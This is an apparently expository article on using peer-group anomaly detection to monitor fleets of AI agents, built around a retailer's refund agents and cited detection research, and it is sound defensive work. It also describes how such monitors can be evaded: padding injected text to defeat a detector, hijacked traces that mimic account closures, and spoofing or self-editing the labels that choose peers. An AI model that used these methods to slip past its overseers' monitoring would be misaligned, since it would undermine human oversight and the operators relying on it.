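# Peer-group anomaly detection for AI agents

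## What it means to compare an agent with its peers

Peer-group anomaly detection monitors AI agents by flagging actions that similar agents do not take in similar circumstances. Suppose an online retailer runs thirty AI agents that handle refund requests. For each request, an agent looks up the order, opens the customer's record, checks the returns policy, and pays or declines the refund. Twenty-nine of the agents read two to four customer records per request. These are the buyer's record and perhaps those of a duplicate account or a gift recipient. The thirtieth agent reads about sixty. It pays the right refunds, no customer has complained, and it is authorized to open every record it reads. A reviewer comparing it with the other agents would still want to know why it reads so many.

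An *agent*, here, is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools such as mail, databases, browsers or code. *TraceAegis* gives a formal version: in the notation of *TraceAegis* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in agents, an agent at step t has a history

h_t = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}),

where each a is an action, such as a tool call, and each o is what came back from the environment. The agent's behaviour is a policy, π, that maps this history to the next action. For a refund agent, a₁ might be a search for an order number, o₁ the order, and a₂ a request for the buyer's record. Since the next action depends on the whole history, the same call can be ordinary in one session and strange in another. Sixty record reads would surprise nobody if the request came from a wholesaler with sixty accounts.

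An operator's *fleet* is all the agents it runs, many or all of which may use the same underlying model. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of one agent's tool calls, with their arguments and results, in one session. Operators get traces from logging code in or around the agent. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes these logs as semi-structured because the logging framework fixes the order and type of the entries, while their contents (questions, retrieved documents, messages) are mostly free text. It also distinguishes logs that keep the inputs and results of each operation from logs that keep only identifiers, times and status. The second kind would be enough to count the thirtieth agent's reads, but an investigator needs the arguments to find out whose records it read.

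A *baseline* is the record of normal behaviour used for comparison with a new action or trace. It is drawn from a *reference population*, the wider set of behaviour available for comparison, such as everything the retailer's agents did last quarter. The *peer group* is the part of that population that a person or algorithm has selected as comparable with the agent under test. Here it consists of the other twenty-nine refund agents and excludes the warehouse agents. An *outlier* is a record far from the records around it, and an *outlier score* is a number that measures how far.

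### Four tests of the same action

Comparison with peers is one of several ways to judge the sixty reads, and it makes most sense next to the others.

The oldest method is a written rule. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (Phua, Lee and colleagues, 2010) describes fraud systems with hard-coded rules that every transaction should meet, such as matching addresses and phone numbers, or limits on price and amount. A rule gives a clear answer and needs no data about anyone else. If the retailer has capped reads at ten records per request, the thirtieth agent breaks the rule when it reads an eleventh record. But if the retailer's only rule is that refund agents may access customer records, all sixty reads are allowed. Simon Hunt, chief product officer of the security vendor Securonix, complains that access controls in general establish whether an identity may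 perform an action but reveal much less about whether the action makes sense.

A second kind of test looks for known bad patterns, which security engineers call signatures. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compares detection methods in a simulated company network built for the purpose. Its signature detector checks each event against 29 such patterns and keeps no memory of earlier events. Such a detector would see sixty unremarkable reads. It could catch the thirtieth agent if the agent went on to mail a customer list to an outside address, or if the customer's message contained a phrase that attackers have already used to hijack agents. When the trick is new, the detector has no pattern to match. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) raises the same objection to models trained on labelled cases of fraud, because they can find only types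 of fraud that have occurred before.

One can also compare an agent with its own past. Canale's behaviour baselines do this for every person, device, service, job and container in the simulation, and flag either a pairing that has never occurred before or a volume far from that entity's mean. If the thirtieth agent read three records per request until Monday and sixty from Tuesday on, this test would flag the change immediately. But it would miss the problem if the agent had been set up with a search tool that returns every customer with the same surname, because the agent would have read sixty records per request since its first day. The test also raises alarms that a comparison with the other agents would prevent. After a product recall, all thirty agents might read three times as many records as usual, and each would depart from its own baseline.

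The agent with the bad search tool stands out from its peers on the first day, regardless of its history, and the recall causes no alarm because it affects the whole group. The comparison can fail if the peers are poorly matched or share the same fault. If the thirtieth agent is the only one that serves wholesale customers, the other twenty-nine are the wrong peers and the alarm is false. If all thirty have the same faulty search tool, sixty reads looks normal for a refund agent and the comparison doesn't reveal the fault. It also doesn't reveal habits that the agents share because they run on the same model.

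### From credit cards to company networks

In 2001, the statisticians Richard Bolton and David Hand recommended peer group analysis for finding fraud on credit card accounts. As Phua and colleagues summarise it, the method uses thirteen weeks of spending to choose a target account's peers, the accounts that behaved most like it. It then compares the target's cumulative mean weekly spending with that of its peers over four further weeks. The suspicion score is a t-statistic, the target's standardised distance from the centroid (the average position) of its peer group.

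With a single quantity, such a distance has the simple form

t = (y − x̄) / s,

where y is the target's value, x̄ the average of the peers and s their standard deviation, a measure of how much they differ among themselves. If the twenty-nine refund agents average 3 reads with a standard deviation of 1, the thirtieth scores (60 − 3)/1 = 57. In a group that averages 30 reads with a standard deviation of 20, the same sixty reads would score 1.5, and few people would look twice. The divisor matters as much as the gap.

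Peer group analysis assumes that accounts that moved together in the past will keep moving together unless something has happened to one of them. It does not require the target to behave as it did before. Break point analysis, the other method Bolton and Hand proposed in 2001, instead compares an account only with its own history. It moves a window of twenty-four transactions along that history, compares the last four with the first twenty, and uses a t-test to rank accounts by how sharply their spending has risen.

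A comparison with an agent's own past can flag behavior that a comparison with its peers does not, and vice versa. A cardholder who spends three times the usual amount in December may depart from the account's history but not from peers who are also buying presents. The reverse case is easier to overlook. Suppose the retailer tells its refund agents to stop opening customers' phone numbers, and twenty-nine of them stop but one carries on. That agent's behavior hasn't changed, so only a comparison with its peers shows the problem.

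Hand and several colleagues later extended the peer method from one quantity to several. Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, summarise each account every midnight by its mean amount spent, its number of transactions and the entropy of its merchant categories, which is a measure of how widely the spending is spread over different types of shop. The score becomes the Mahalanobis distance,

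√((y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ)),

in which y is the target's list of three values, μ the peers' mean and C their covariance matrix. The matrix adjusts for how much the peers vary on each measure and for measures that tend to rise together. An account above a threshold, which the analyst has to choose from outside, gets a fraud flag. Weston and colleagues also warn that fraud may already have got into the peer group. Their remedy is a heuristic: an account that has itself strayed far from its own peers should not count as anybody else's peer on that day, so they keep the 75% of each group that lie closest to their own groups. Even so, they say, the method will not work for every account, because some accounts have no peers that track them well.

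This arithmetic also works for measurements other than money. In *Fault mining using peer group analysis* (2012), Weston, Adams and colleagues proposed using it to find faults in large collections of devices, where a device's peers are other devices that have behaved similarly.

In computer security the idea became a product category. Gartner, a research firm, published its first market guide to "user behavior analytics" in August 2014, according to Veriato's *The Rise of User Behavior Analytics*. The category then mainly concerned people, and covered insiders, targeted attacks and financial fraud. By the following year Gartner had renamed it user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) and extended it to devices, applications and other things that act on a network. A press release from Varonis (2015), a vendor, quotes Gartner's advice that year to favour tools that profile users together with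 their peer groups and devices. The 2018 edition, *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics* (Sadowski, Litan and colleagues, 2018), defines the field by profiles built "across time and peer group horizons", which combines break point analysis and peer group analysis, at least in spirit.

In the 2018 guide, Sadowski and colleagues write that profiling had not yet proved effective for privileged users, developers and knowledgeable insiders, whose work is so irregular that a baseline means little. Organisations would still have to write some rules for these people themselves. They see rules, thresholds and signatures as complements to the newer analytics, since pattern matching remains an efficient way to catch known threats in real time. Vendors have since begun to offer profiling for AI agents, with separate baselines for them. A security executive at the vendor Exabeam argues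 in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* that activity at three in the morning may be a warning sign in an employee but is normal in an agent.

### Unusual and harmful

Every version of the method measures how unusual a behaviour is, but the operator cares about harm. The refund agents can provide examples of both harmful and harmless behaviour, whether unusual or common.

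| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | An agent opens the buyer's record and the order, then pays the refund. | Every refund agent copies customers' home addresses into a notes field that outside contractors can read. |
| **Unusual** | One agent opens sixty records because it alone handles a wholesaler with sixty accounts. | One agent obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's message and collects the addresses of strangers. |

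Peer comparison correctly ignores the ordinary refund and flags the hijacked agent. It also flags the wholesaler's agent, which takes up a reviewer's time unnecessarily. Its worse mistake is missing the addresses copied into the notes field, because the leak continues without an alert. Sadowski and colleagues described this problem in human users. If a person or peer group behaves badly from the start of profiling, continued bad behaviour will match the baseline. They suggest rebuilding the profiles from time to time, which helps if the bad behaviour has since stopped or become rarer. If all thirty agents still copy the addresses, the new baseline will also contain the leak.

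Unusual but harmless behavior is common enough that anyone testing a detector has to plan for it. Canale added incident response by staff, nightly backups, product launches and newly installed software to the simulated network, and labeled each one so that every false alarm could be traced to its cause. A backup, for example, can look like theft because both involve reading a lot of data at an odd hour.

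An outlier score is only grounds for opening a trace. Bolton and Hand call it a fundamental point that "we can seldom be certain, by statistical analysis alone", that anyone has committed fraud. They use suspicion scores to rank records, because investigating every record costs too much. Investigators start with the highest scores, or with those that have suddenly risen. When fraud is rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly legitimate records. In their example, one record in a thousand is fraudulent and a detector correctly classifies 99% of the fraudulent records and 99% of the legitimate ones, yet only about 9 of every 100 records it flags are fraudulent.

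In the refund case, a reviewer would open the thirtieth agent's trace and look at the arguments of its searches. A search on the surname "Smith" that returned sixty customers points to a badly configured tool. Sixty accounts under one company name mean that the agent belongs in a different peer group. A paragraph in the customer's message telling the agent to gather addresses means there has been an attack, and somebody has to find out where the addresses went. Hunt's list of possible causes of a deviation is similar: misuse, compromise, configuration drift, or a legitimate change in how people use the agent. The score is 57 in all of these cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart, and a retailer that shut the agent down on the score alone could cut off its wholesale customers without good reason.

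A low anomaly score also doesn't show that an agent behaved properly. If an agent reads three records, as its peers do, and passes one of them to a stranger, its score for the number of records read is still zero.

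## What is compared, and with which peers

The thirtieth refund agent was easy to compare with the others because someone had already decided to count customer records per request. A log contains calls, arguments and results rather than counts like this, so an analyst has to choose which of these to turn into numbers and which peers' numbers to compare them with. These choices come before any scoring, and a bad one can cause a good scoring method to miss the sixty customer records.

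### From a trace to a record

A *record* is the set of numbers an analyst computes from one step of a trace (a single call with its arguments and result), a window of consecutive steps, or the whole session.

If the record is a single step, the operator can stop a strange action before it takes effect, but each of the sixty reads alone looks like any other agent's reads. A window of, say, the last sixteen calls would catch a burst of reads while the session is still running, but would miss the same reads if the agent spread them out between other calls. A session-level record has the full count but arrives after the refund has gone out. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, score finished sessions and so describe their setting as an audit. Sometimes even a session is too short. An agent that reads four records for every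 request stays within the normal range each time, and only a weekly total shows that it never reads fewer. Averaging over a long record also dilutes individual steps. In a session of 63 steps, one bad step makes up less than 2% of any average over the steps.

All this assumes the operator knows which steps belong together. In Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, a software company's security chief describes AI activity that lasted thirty seconds on a virtual machine. In such a case, a security team may see the network traffic but struggle to tell which agent produced it, especially if another process created the agent for a single job.

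The simplest record counts how often the agent called each tool. Suppose the refund agents have five tools: find_order, read_customer, read_policy, send_refund and send_mail. For an ordinary request, an agent finds the order, reads the records of the buyer and a gift recipient, reads the returns policy and sends the refund. Its counts are (1, 2, 1, 1, 0). These counts leave out the sequence of the calls, their arguments and their results. They also depend on a fixed list of tools, so they don't include calls to any tool the retailer adds later.

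Abbasi and colleagues also use ten behavioural features that don't name any tool. The table calculates them for three invented refund sessions. An order is 400 characters long, a customer record 600, the policy 1,500 and a refund confirmation 100. The refund tool takes three arguments and the others take one each. In the second session, the agent calls read_customer sixty times. In the third, it calls the same tool once, with a surname, and gets sixty records in one result.

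| Feature | Ordinary request | Sixty separate reads | One search, sixty records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 5 | 63 | 4 |
| Distinct tools | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tool diversity (distinct tools ÷ steps) | 0.80 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Immediate repeats of a tool | 1 | 59 | 0 |
| Writing calls | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of writing calls | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Most arguments in a call | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean arguments per call | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
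| Longest result (characters) | 1,500 | 1,500 | 36,000 |
| Mean result length (characters) | 640 | 603 | 9,500 |

Each column is a vector of ten numbers that can be compared with other vectors. The session with sixty separate reads stands out in the number of steps, the repeats and the diversity, while the length of its results looks ordinary. In the session with a single search, the tool counts, (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), look slightly tidier than the ordinary session's, and only the length of the results is unusual. Both sessions expose the same sixty customers. A retailer worried about customer data would do better to count the customer records in the results, but somebody has to think of that feature and write code for it.

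Some of the ten features are also only approximate. A call counts as writing if the tool's name contains one of fourteen keywords, such as "send", "delete", "transfer" or "share". Abbasi and colleagues had an AI assistant label which tools in their main benchmark change something. By those labels, a keyword match was right 96% of the time, but the keywords missed 56% of the tools that change something. For example, if the retailer's refund tool had been named pay_customer, calls to it might have counted as reading.

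Counts and totals also can't show that an agent paid before it read the policy. For that, the record has to keep the order of the calls, for example as a list of tool names that a small neural network reads one after another. But many tasks have more than one correct order. *TraceAegis* gives the example of an agent that directs patients to clinic departments. For a patient with a painful ankle and psychological complaints, the agent looks up symptom keywords, analyses the description, and then calls the orthopaedics and psychiatry tools in either order. A detector that compares whole sequences may treat one of these correct sessions as new. *TraceAegis* therefore infers from past sessions which tools depend on which, and splits each session into smaller units. Both orders then yield the same two units, (keywords, analysis, orthopaedics) and (keywords, analysis, psychiatry). A session can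 still have a familiar order and make no sense, as when the agent sends somebody with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, so *TraceAegis* checks meaning after it checks order.

Text embeddings are a more general way to capture meaning in the record. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. In one of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues test, each step becomes a line of text with the tool's name, its arguments and its result, and a ready-made model embeds the line. A new tool called get_client_profile would then probably get a vector close to that of read_customer, although a method that counts tool calls would treat the two as unrelated. To get one vector for a session, an analyst can average the vectors of its steps, which causes the dilution described above, or pass the sequence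 to a further model.

Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on several of these records and got the best results from step embeddings. They used AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions, some of which an attacker has hijacked. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hijacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is guessing. Tool counts alone reached 0.777, the ten behavioural features 0.830, both together 0.879, the order of calls combined with the ten features 0.936, and step embeddings 0.998. These detectors learned from labelled attacks, which a peer comparison doesn't have, so the figures are only a rough guide to what it could achieve with the same records.

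The near-perfect result for embeddings is less impressive than it looks, because a plain word-frequency model did just as well, at 0.999. Abbasi and colleagues found that the software that generated the benchmark had used different text templates for normal and hijacked sessions. For example, the word "2026" appeared in 74% of the normal training sessions and in under 5% of the hijacked ones. Embeddings capture a text's style as well as its content, so sessions can be close together just because they are written in the same style.

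Tool names can mislead in a similar way, because they may identify the task more than the behaviour. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) tested a detector that used tool names, a code computed from the arguments, and response lengths. Abbasi and colleagues report that its AUROC fell from 0.898 to 0.640 when it was tested only on tasks absent from training. Performance with their own tool counts did not drop in a similar test, but all the tasks in a domain of their benchmark share one set of tools.

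An attacker may also control a feature. In AgentDrift, hijacked sessions tend to have shorter results, and the trained detectors relied on this. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the text that the attacker plants in a result. The detector that used tool counts and behavioural features then caught 3% of hijacked sessions, down from 77%. They didn't test whether the padded attacks would still have fooled the agents. Even so, if a retailer scores refund sessions by the length of customers' messages, customers can influence their scores by changing how much they write.

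### What counts as near

Once sessions are vectors, an analyst needs a distance between them. The usual choice is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences,

d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x_d − y_d)²).

Euclidean distance gives misleading results on raw features. Using only steps and mean result length from the table, the ordinary session is (5, 640) and the session with sixty separate reads is (63, 603). A third session, ordinary except for a longer returns policy, is (5, 900). The distance from the ordinary session to the one with sixty reads is √(58² + 37²) ≈ 69, while the distance to the one with the longer policy is 260. The session with sixty reads is therefore the closer match, because a character counts as much as a step and there are far more characters than steps.

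The usual fix is to subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that every feature is measured in units of its own ordinary variation. If the number of steps has a standard deviation of 2 and mean result length has a standard deviation of 200, the sixty reads are now 29 units away and the longer policy is 1.3 units away.

An outlier's score depends on which sessions are used to calculate the mean and standard deviation. If twenty-nine agents take 5 steps and one takes 63, the mean over all thirty is 6.9 and the standard deviation is 10.4, so the outlier is only 5.4 standard deviations from the mean. The result would be the same if it had taken six million steps, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the outlier's distance from the mean. (With n values, none can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, and √29 is 5.4.) Abbasi and colleagues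 avoid this by calculating both figures from the training sessions. A fleet operator can use sessions from an earlier period or leave out the agent under test, as in the calculation that gave the thirtieth agent a t-score of 57.

Scaling also gives every feature the same weight, even when some should count for less. In the table, the sixty reads change the number of steps, the diversity, the repeats and the share of writing calls, so one fact counts four times. An analyst who adds a fifth feature measuring the same thing unintentionally raises its weight again. The Mahalanobis distance, which Weston and colleagues used for credit cards, corrects for features that rise and fall together, but not for how relevant each feature is to the question. *Conditional anomaly detection methods for patient-management alert systems* (2026), an older hospital paper posted online that year, warns that duplicated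 or irrelevant features can bias both distances. One answer is to learn the weights from data, giving more weight to features that help predict the behaviour under test. Valko (2011), in *Adaptive graph-based algorithms for conditional anomaly detection and semi-supervised learning*, reports that learned distances helped his group pick more suitable comparison patients.

More features also make distances less informative, even when the scaling is right. Suppose each of d standardised features varies independently and follows a normal distribution. The difference between two ordinary sessions on one feature has a variance of 2, so their squared distance averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). If a session is ordinary except on one feature, where it lies 6 standard deviations from the mean, its squared distance from any ordinary session is 35 higher on average, whatever the value of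 d.

With 10 features, ordinary squared distances average about 20, with a standard deviation of 9, so an extra 35 stands out. The embedding model that Abbasi and colleagues use produces 768 numbers per step. If those were 768 independent features, ordinary squared distances would average about 1,536, with a standard deviation of 78, and an extra 35 would be too small to notice. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is √(2/d), so as features are added, the nearest and farthest records end up at almost the same distance. The problem is less severe with real embeddings because their numbers are correlated and behave like a smaller set of independent ones. An anomaly that changes many numbers at once is also easier to find than one that changes a single number.

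Analysts who work with embeddings often compare directions instead, using the cosine of the angle between two vectors, (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). This removes differences in overall magnitude but leaves the number of dimensions unchanged.

Valko describes two older techniques that do address it. Lazarevic and Kumar repeatedly score every record on a random subset of the features and merge the scores, so a record that is odd in only two or three features has a chance to stand out in some rounds. Aggarwal and Yu look for sparse combinations of feature values. They divide each feature into ten ranges, each holding a tenth of the records, so any combination of ranges from three features should hold about one record in a thousand if the features are independent. Records in a combination that holds far fewer are suspicious. For an operator with twenty well-chosen features, though, the simplest protection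 is to keep the list short.

### Ways of choosing peers

The most direct way to choose peers is by what the operator has declared about each agent: its role, tools, permissions, model version and current task. The retailer compares refund agents with refund agents because it assigned them that role. Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu (2022), in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection*, similarly group hospitals by the patients they treat and the kinds of care they give. Declared attributes are easy to collect, easy to explain to an auditor, and fixed before the agent does anything. But they are only as reliable as the operator's records, which list the agent that serves wholesalers as a refund agent. An agent that can edit its own label, or somebody who has hijacked it, can also choose its peers, which is a reason for the operator to sign the label.

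Grouping agents by an attribute hides differences associated with that attribute. Suppose the retailer moves half the refund agents to a new model version, and those agents begin to read one unnecessary record per request. The difference is visible in a group that contains both versions, but if the retailer forms one group per version, every agent matches its peers and the comparison doesn't reveal the change.

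An analyst can also ignore the labels and group agents by how they behave, as Bolton and Hand did when they matched credit card accounts on past spending. This would put the wholesaler's agent with other agents that handle many accounts, whatever their job titles. This method needs no documentation and adapts when agents change jobs. But the behaviour that places an agent in a group may be the same behaviour that should be questioned.

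The remaining approach keeps all the agents in one pool and describes the circumstances of each session, so an agent's peers can change from one session to the next. An agent that handles a consumer's refund in the morning and a wholesaler's in the afternoon has different peers for each. This suits AI agents better than it suits people, because an operator can give the same agent quite different jobs within an hour.

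### Unusual for the task

*Conditional anomaly detection* is the formal version of this. Valko defines it as finding unusual values for some variables given the values of the others. In his example, the dose of a drug rises with the patient's age. High doses and young patients are both common, but a young patient on a high dose is an anomaly.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2007), in *Conditional Anomaly Detection*, worried that people would stop using software that reports too many unremarkable records as anomalies. They therefore ask the user to divide the attributes into two groups. *Environmental* attributes are those the user would never treat as signs of trouble in themselves, but they affect what to expect of the other attributes, which can indicate trouble directly. For the retailer, the type of customer and the requested task are environmental, while the number of records read and the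 tools called are possible signs of trouble.

In the model, as Valko explains it, the environmental values x fall into clusters U₁, U₂ and so on, and the indicator values y into clusters V₁, V₂ and so on. Each cluster is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. A table of probabilities, p(Vⱼ | Uᵢ), links the two sets. The density of y given x is

f(y | x) = Σᵢ p(Uᵢ | x) Σⱼ p(Vⱼ | Uᵢ) f(y | Vⱼ),

and a low value means an anomaly. Suppose U₁ is requests from consumers and U₂ requests from wholesalers, V₁ is sessions with about three reads and V₂ sessions with about sixty. If p(V₂ | U₁) = 0.001 and p(V₂ | U₂) = 0.9, a session with sixty reads is 900 times as likely for a wholesaler as for a consumer, and only the consumer's session deserves an alert. Nobody has to supply the clusters or the probabilities. Song and colleagues estimate them with expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates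 between assigning records to clusters and refitting the clusters to the assigned records.

For example, suppose the retailer's fleet handles 10,000 sessions in a week, of which 9,800 are refunds and 200 are requests to close an account. Closing an account requires a delete_record call and almost never involves a payment.

| Action | Whole fleet | Refund sessions | Account closures |
|---|---|---|---|
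| Calls delete_record | 192 of 10,000 (1.9%) | 2 of 9,800 (0.02%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Calls send_refund | 9,001 of 10,000 (90%) | 9,000 of 9,800 (92%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |

Deleting a record is rare across the fleet, so a detector that compares each session with all the others would flag 192 sessions, 190 of them harmless. A detector that compares sessions with the same task would flag the two refund sessions in which an agent deleted a record. The fleet-wide comparison would also miss a session in which an agent sent a refund while closing an account, because sending refunds is the fleet's most common action. That session belongs near the top of a reviewer's list.

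One of the measures Valko reviews puts both cases on a single scale, by dividing the frequency of a combination by the frequency one would expect if its parts were unrelated:

r = P(action, task) / (P(action) · P(task)).

Low values of r are suspicious. Deleting during an account closure gives r ≈ 49, while deleting during a refund gives 0.011 and paying during a closure gives 0.006. Because r divides by how common the action and the task each are, neither becomes suspicious merely by being rare.

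These comparisons require the operator to know the agent's task, which the logs may not contain. *TraceAegis* deliberately works from records at the gateway between agent and tools, which hold each tool's input and output but not the instructions the agent received. Help Net Security says that to assess an agent's action, a security team may need to know what somebody asked the agent to do and whose permissions it used. The same article reports a survey by the vendor Abnormal AI in which nearly half the respondents rated their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing what is normal for AI agents, while about two in five rated them very or extremely effective. The respondents probably had different ideas of what a baseline is.

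An operator without task labels has to take them from the assignment, not infer them from the trace. A hijacked refund agent that deletes customer records leaves a trace that looks like an account closure. If a program labels it as one, it will compare the agent with agents that close accounts, and the deletions will look normal. An outsider may still have written part of the assignment. For example, if the customer type comes from the customer's own message, an attacker can change the agent's peer group by claiming to be a wholesaler with sixty accounts.

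The detector also stops flagging unusual values of any variable used as context. If the retailer treats the amount of data an agent retrieves as context, it can find sessions that are odd for their size, but not sessions that are too large. Song and colleagues let the user choose the context variables, since the choice depends on what the user would regard as a problem.

In *Deep Context-Conditioned Anomaly Detection for Tabular Data*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automate the choice of context. They briefly train a neural network with each feature in turn as the context and keep the feature that lets the network predict held-out normal records best. Averaged over eight datasets, the AUROC rose from 0.760 without context to 0.797 with the chosen context. The best context in hindsight would have given 0.839. On a network intrusion dataset, the method chose the feature that records whether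 the user logged in as a guest, and the AUROC fell from 0.674 to 0.639, although another feature would have raised it to 0.872. The choice of context can therefore matter more than whether to use one. Predicting normal records well is an imperfect guide to that choice, and it doesn't indicate what an operator would be willing to excuse.

### Broad groups and narrow groups

King and colleagues explain the benefit of context with a standard identity, the law of total variance:

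Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | C)] + Var(E[Y | C]).

Y is the behaviour and C the context. The first term on the right is the average variation within a context, and the second is the variation between the contexts' averages. The variance of a broad peer group includes both. If the contexts differ a lot, the second term is much larger than the first, and almost no behaviour looks anomalous compared with the group.

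Suppose 90% of refund sessions come from consumers and have 3 reads on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The other 10% come from wholesalers and have 60 reads on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The variance within contexts is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, and the variance between contexts is 0.9 × 0.1 × 57² ≈ 292. All sessions together have a mean of 8.7 and a standard deviation of about 17. A consumer session with 20 reads is well under one standard deviation from that mean, so it would not be flagged, while a wholesale session with 60 reads is about three standard deviations away and raises a false alarm. Compared only with sessions in its own context, the consumer session is 17 standard deviations from the mean and the wholesale session is exactly at the mean.

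Narrower groups contain fewer sessions, which makes it harder to tell what is normal. If the retailer divides its 10,000 weekly sessions by five tasks, four sets of permissions, three model versions and ten types of customer, it gets 600 groups with an average of about 17 sessions each, and many groups will have fewer. If none of 17 sessions contains a certain action, the true rate of that action could still be as high as 16%, at the usual 95% confidence. An action that is normal in one session out of seven could therefore look unprecedented. If none of 9,800 sessions contains the action, the upper limit is 0.03%, so a first occurrence is evidence that the session is unusual. Small groups also give unreliable standard deviations. If three agents each read exactly 3 records, their standard deviation is zero, and an agent that reads 4 is infinitely many standard deviations from their mean.

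A session in an entirely new context has no peers. Valko calls such records *isolated points* and treats them as a problem because a method may label the behaviour anomalous when only the context is unusual. If the retailer's first request from a hospital leads to thirty reads, there are no earlier hospital requests to show whether thirty is a lot. A detector that returns "no comparison available" is more useful here than one that returns a high anomaly score.

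Between the extremes, an analyst can let small groups borrow from large ones. The estimated rate of an action becomes a weighted average,

(n · group rate + k · fleet rate) / (n + k),

where n is the number of sessions in the group and k says how many sessions' worth of trust the fleet deserves. With k = 50, a group of 17 sessions without any deletions gets an estimated rate of 1.4%, close to the fleet's 1.9%. A group of 5,000 gets 0.02%, and its own experience decides. King and colleagues build a different safeguard into their choice of context. Their criterion adds the logarithm of how common each context is, so a context that chops the data into rare pieces has to earn its place by predicting behaviour much better.

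They also give each context its own threshold by dividing every score by the highest score from that context in training. This keeps a variable group such as the wholesalers from using up all the alerts. But they train only on normal records. In a retailer's logs, a single undetected bad session could produce that highest score, and in a small group it would raise the threshold for everyone.

### When misbehaving agents become each other's peers

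Grouping agents by behaviour can hide a fault that several of them share, and more data doesn't fix this. Suppose the retailer compares each refund agent with five peers, the agents whose number of reads per request is closest to its own. If one agent reads sixty records and the rest read about three, its peers are ordinary agents and it stands out by about 57. If six agents have the faulty search tool and read between 58 and 62 records, each one's peers are the other five, and the comparison leaves out the 24 agents that still read about three. The largest gap is then 4, so all six look normal, as they would if each read six thousand.

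Valko makes the same criticism of nearest-neighbour methods for conditional anomalies. These methods accept a cluster of anomalous cases as normal because they ignore the data beyond the nearest neighbours. He instead links all the cases in a network by similarity and lets information spread along the links, so that the larger population around a small cluster also influences the result for that cluster. This helps if the cluster has links to that population, but six agents that resemble nobody else have few.

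The obvious solution is to choose peers on one set of features and compare them on another. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) does this for machines with many sensors, to find which sensor reveals the fault. Its method retrieves earlier periods that resemble the current one on the sensors that look normal, and uses them for comparison. Using randomly chosen normal periods instead led to several sensors being wrongly implicated, because those periods mixed different operating states. For the refund agents, the equivalent is to match sessions on task, customer type and order value, and then compare the number of reads. The six faulty agents would then have ordinary agents among their peers and would stand out again.

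However, the features used to choose peers must not depend on the behavior being tested. Suppose the retailer tests the number of reads but chooses peers by the number of steps. A session with sixty separate reads has 63 steps, so its peers are other sessions of about 63 steps, most of which are that long because their agents also read sixty records. The sixty reads then look normal. Total running time, the amount of text retrieved and the cost of the session have the same problem. The retailer can instead choose peers by the customer's request and the value of the order, which the agent can't have changed because they were settled before its first call.

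Peers can also be chosen using data from earlier weeks than those being tested, as in Bolton and Hand's method. If the six agents got the faulty search tool last Monday, peers chosen from the month before would be ordinary refund agents, and all six would stand out by Tuesday. If they have had the tool since they were first deployed, they would already be grouped together in the previous month's data and would not stand out from their peers.

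## Scoring unusual behaviour by distance and by local density

Once the retailer has records, a distance measure and a pool of peers, it can score how unusual each agent's behaviour is. The t-score used for credit cards measures how far an account lies from its group's average, which works if the group has a single centre. A pool of agents with different jobs has several centres, so its average can fall where there are no agents.

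Suppose nine agents fetch customer records for the retailer's staff. Four answer look-ups and read an average of 10, 11, 12 and 13 records per task. Another four compile reports and read 40, 50, 60 and 70. The ninth reads 18, which fits neither job. Nobody has recorded which agent does which job, so the retailer has to compare all nine together. Their mean is 31.6 and their standard deviation is 23.7, so the ninth agent is only about 0.6 standard deviations from the mean, closer than every other agent except the one that reads 40. Nearest-neighbour methods compare each agent with the few agents most like it instead of with the overall mean.

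### Distance to the k-th neighbour

In 2000, Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim, in *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets*, proposed scoring a record p by

D_k(p) = the distance from p to its k-th closest record.

This is the *k-nearest-neighbour distance*. The analyst chooses k and n, and the n records with the largest distances are reported as outliers. An earlier definition by Knorr and Ng called a record an outlier if few others lay within a fixed radius of it. Ramaswamy and colleagues objected that a good radius is hard to guess and that a yes-or-no answer gives no ranking.

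With k = 2, the agent at 18 scores 6, because its nearest neighbour is at 13, a distance of 5, and its second nearest is at 12, a distance of 6. The agent at 40 has its nearest neighbours at 50 and 60 and scores 20, as does the agent at 70. The agents at 50 and 60 score 10, and the look-up agents score 1 or 2. If the retailer asks for the two strongest outliers, it gets the agents at 40 and 70, which are doing ordinary report work. Any threshold low enough to catch the agent at 18 also catches every report agent.

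The score fails here because record counts vary more among report agents than among look-up agents. A difference of ten records is small between report agents and huge between look-up agents, but D_k gives it the same weight in both groups.

### The local outlier factor, step by step

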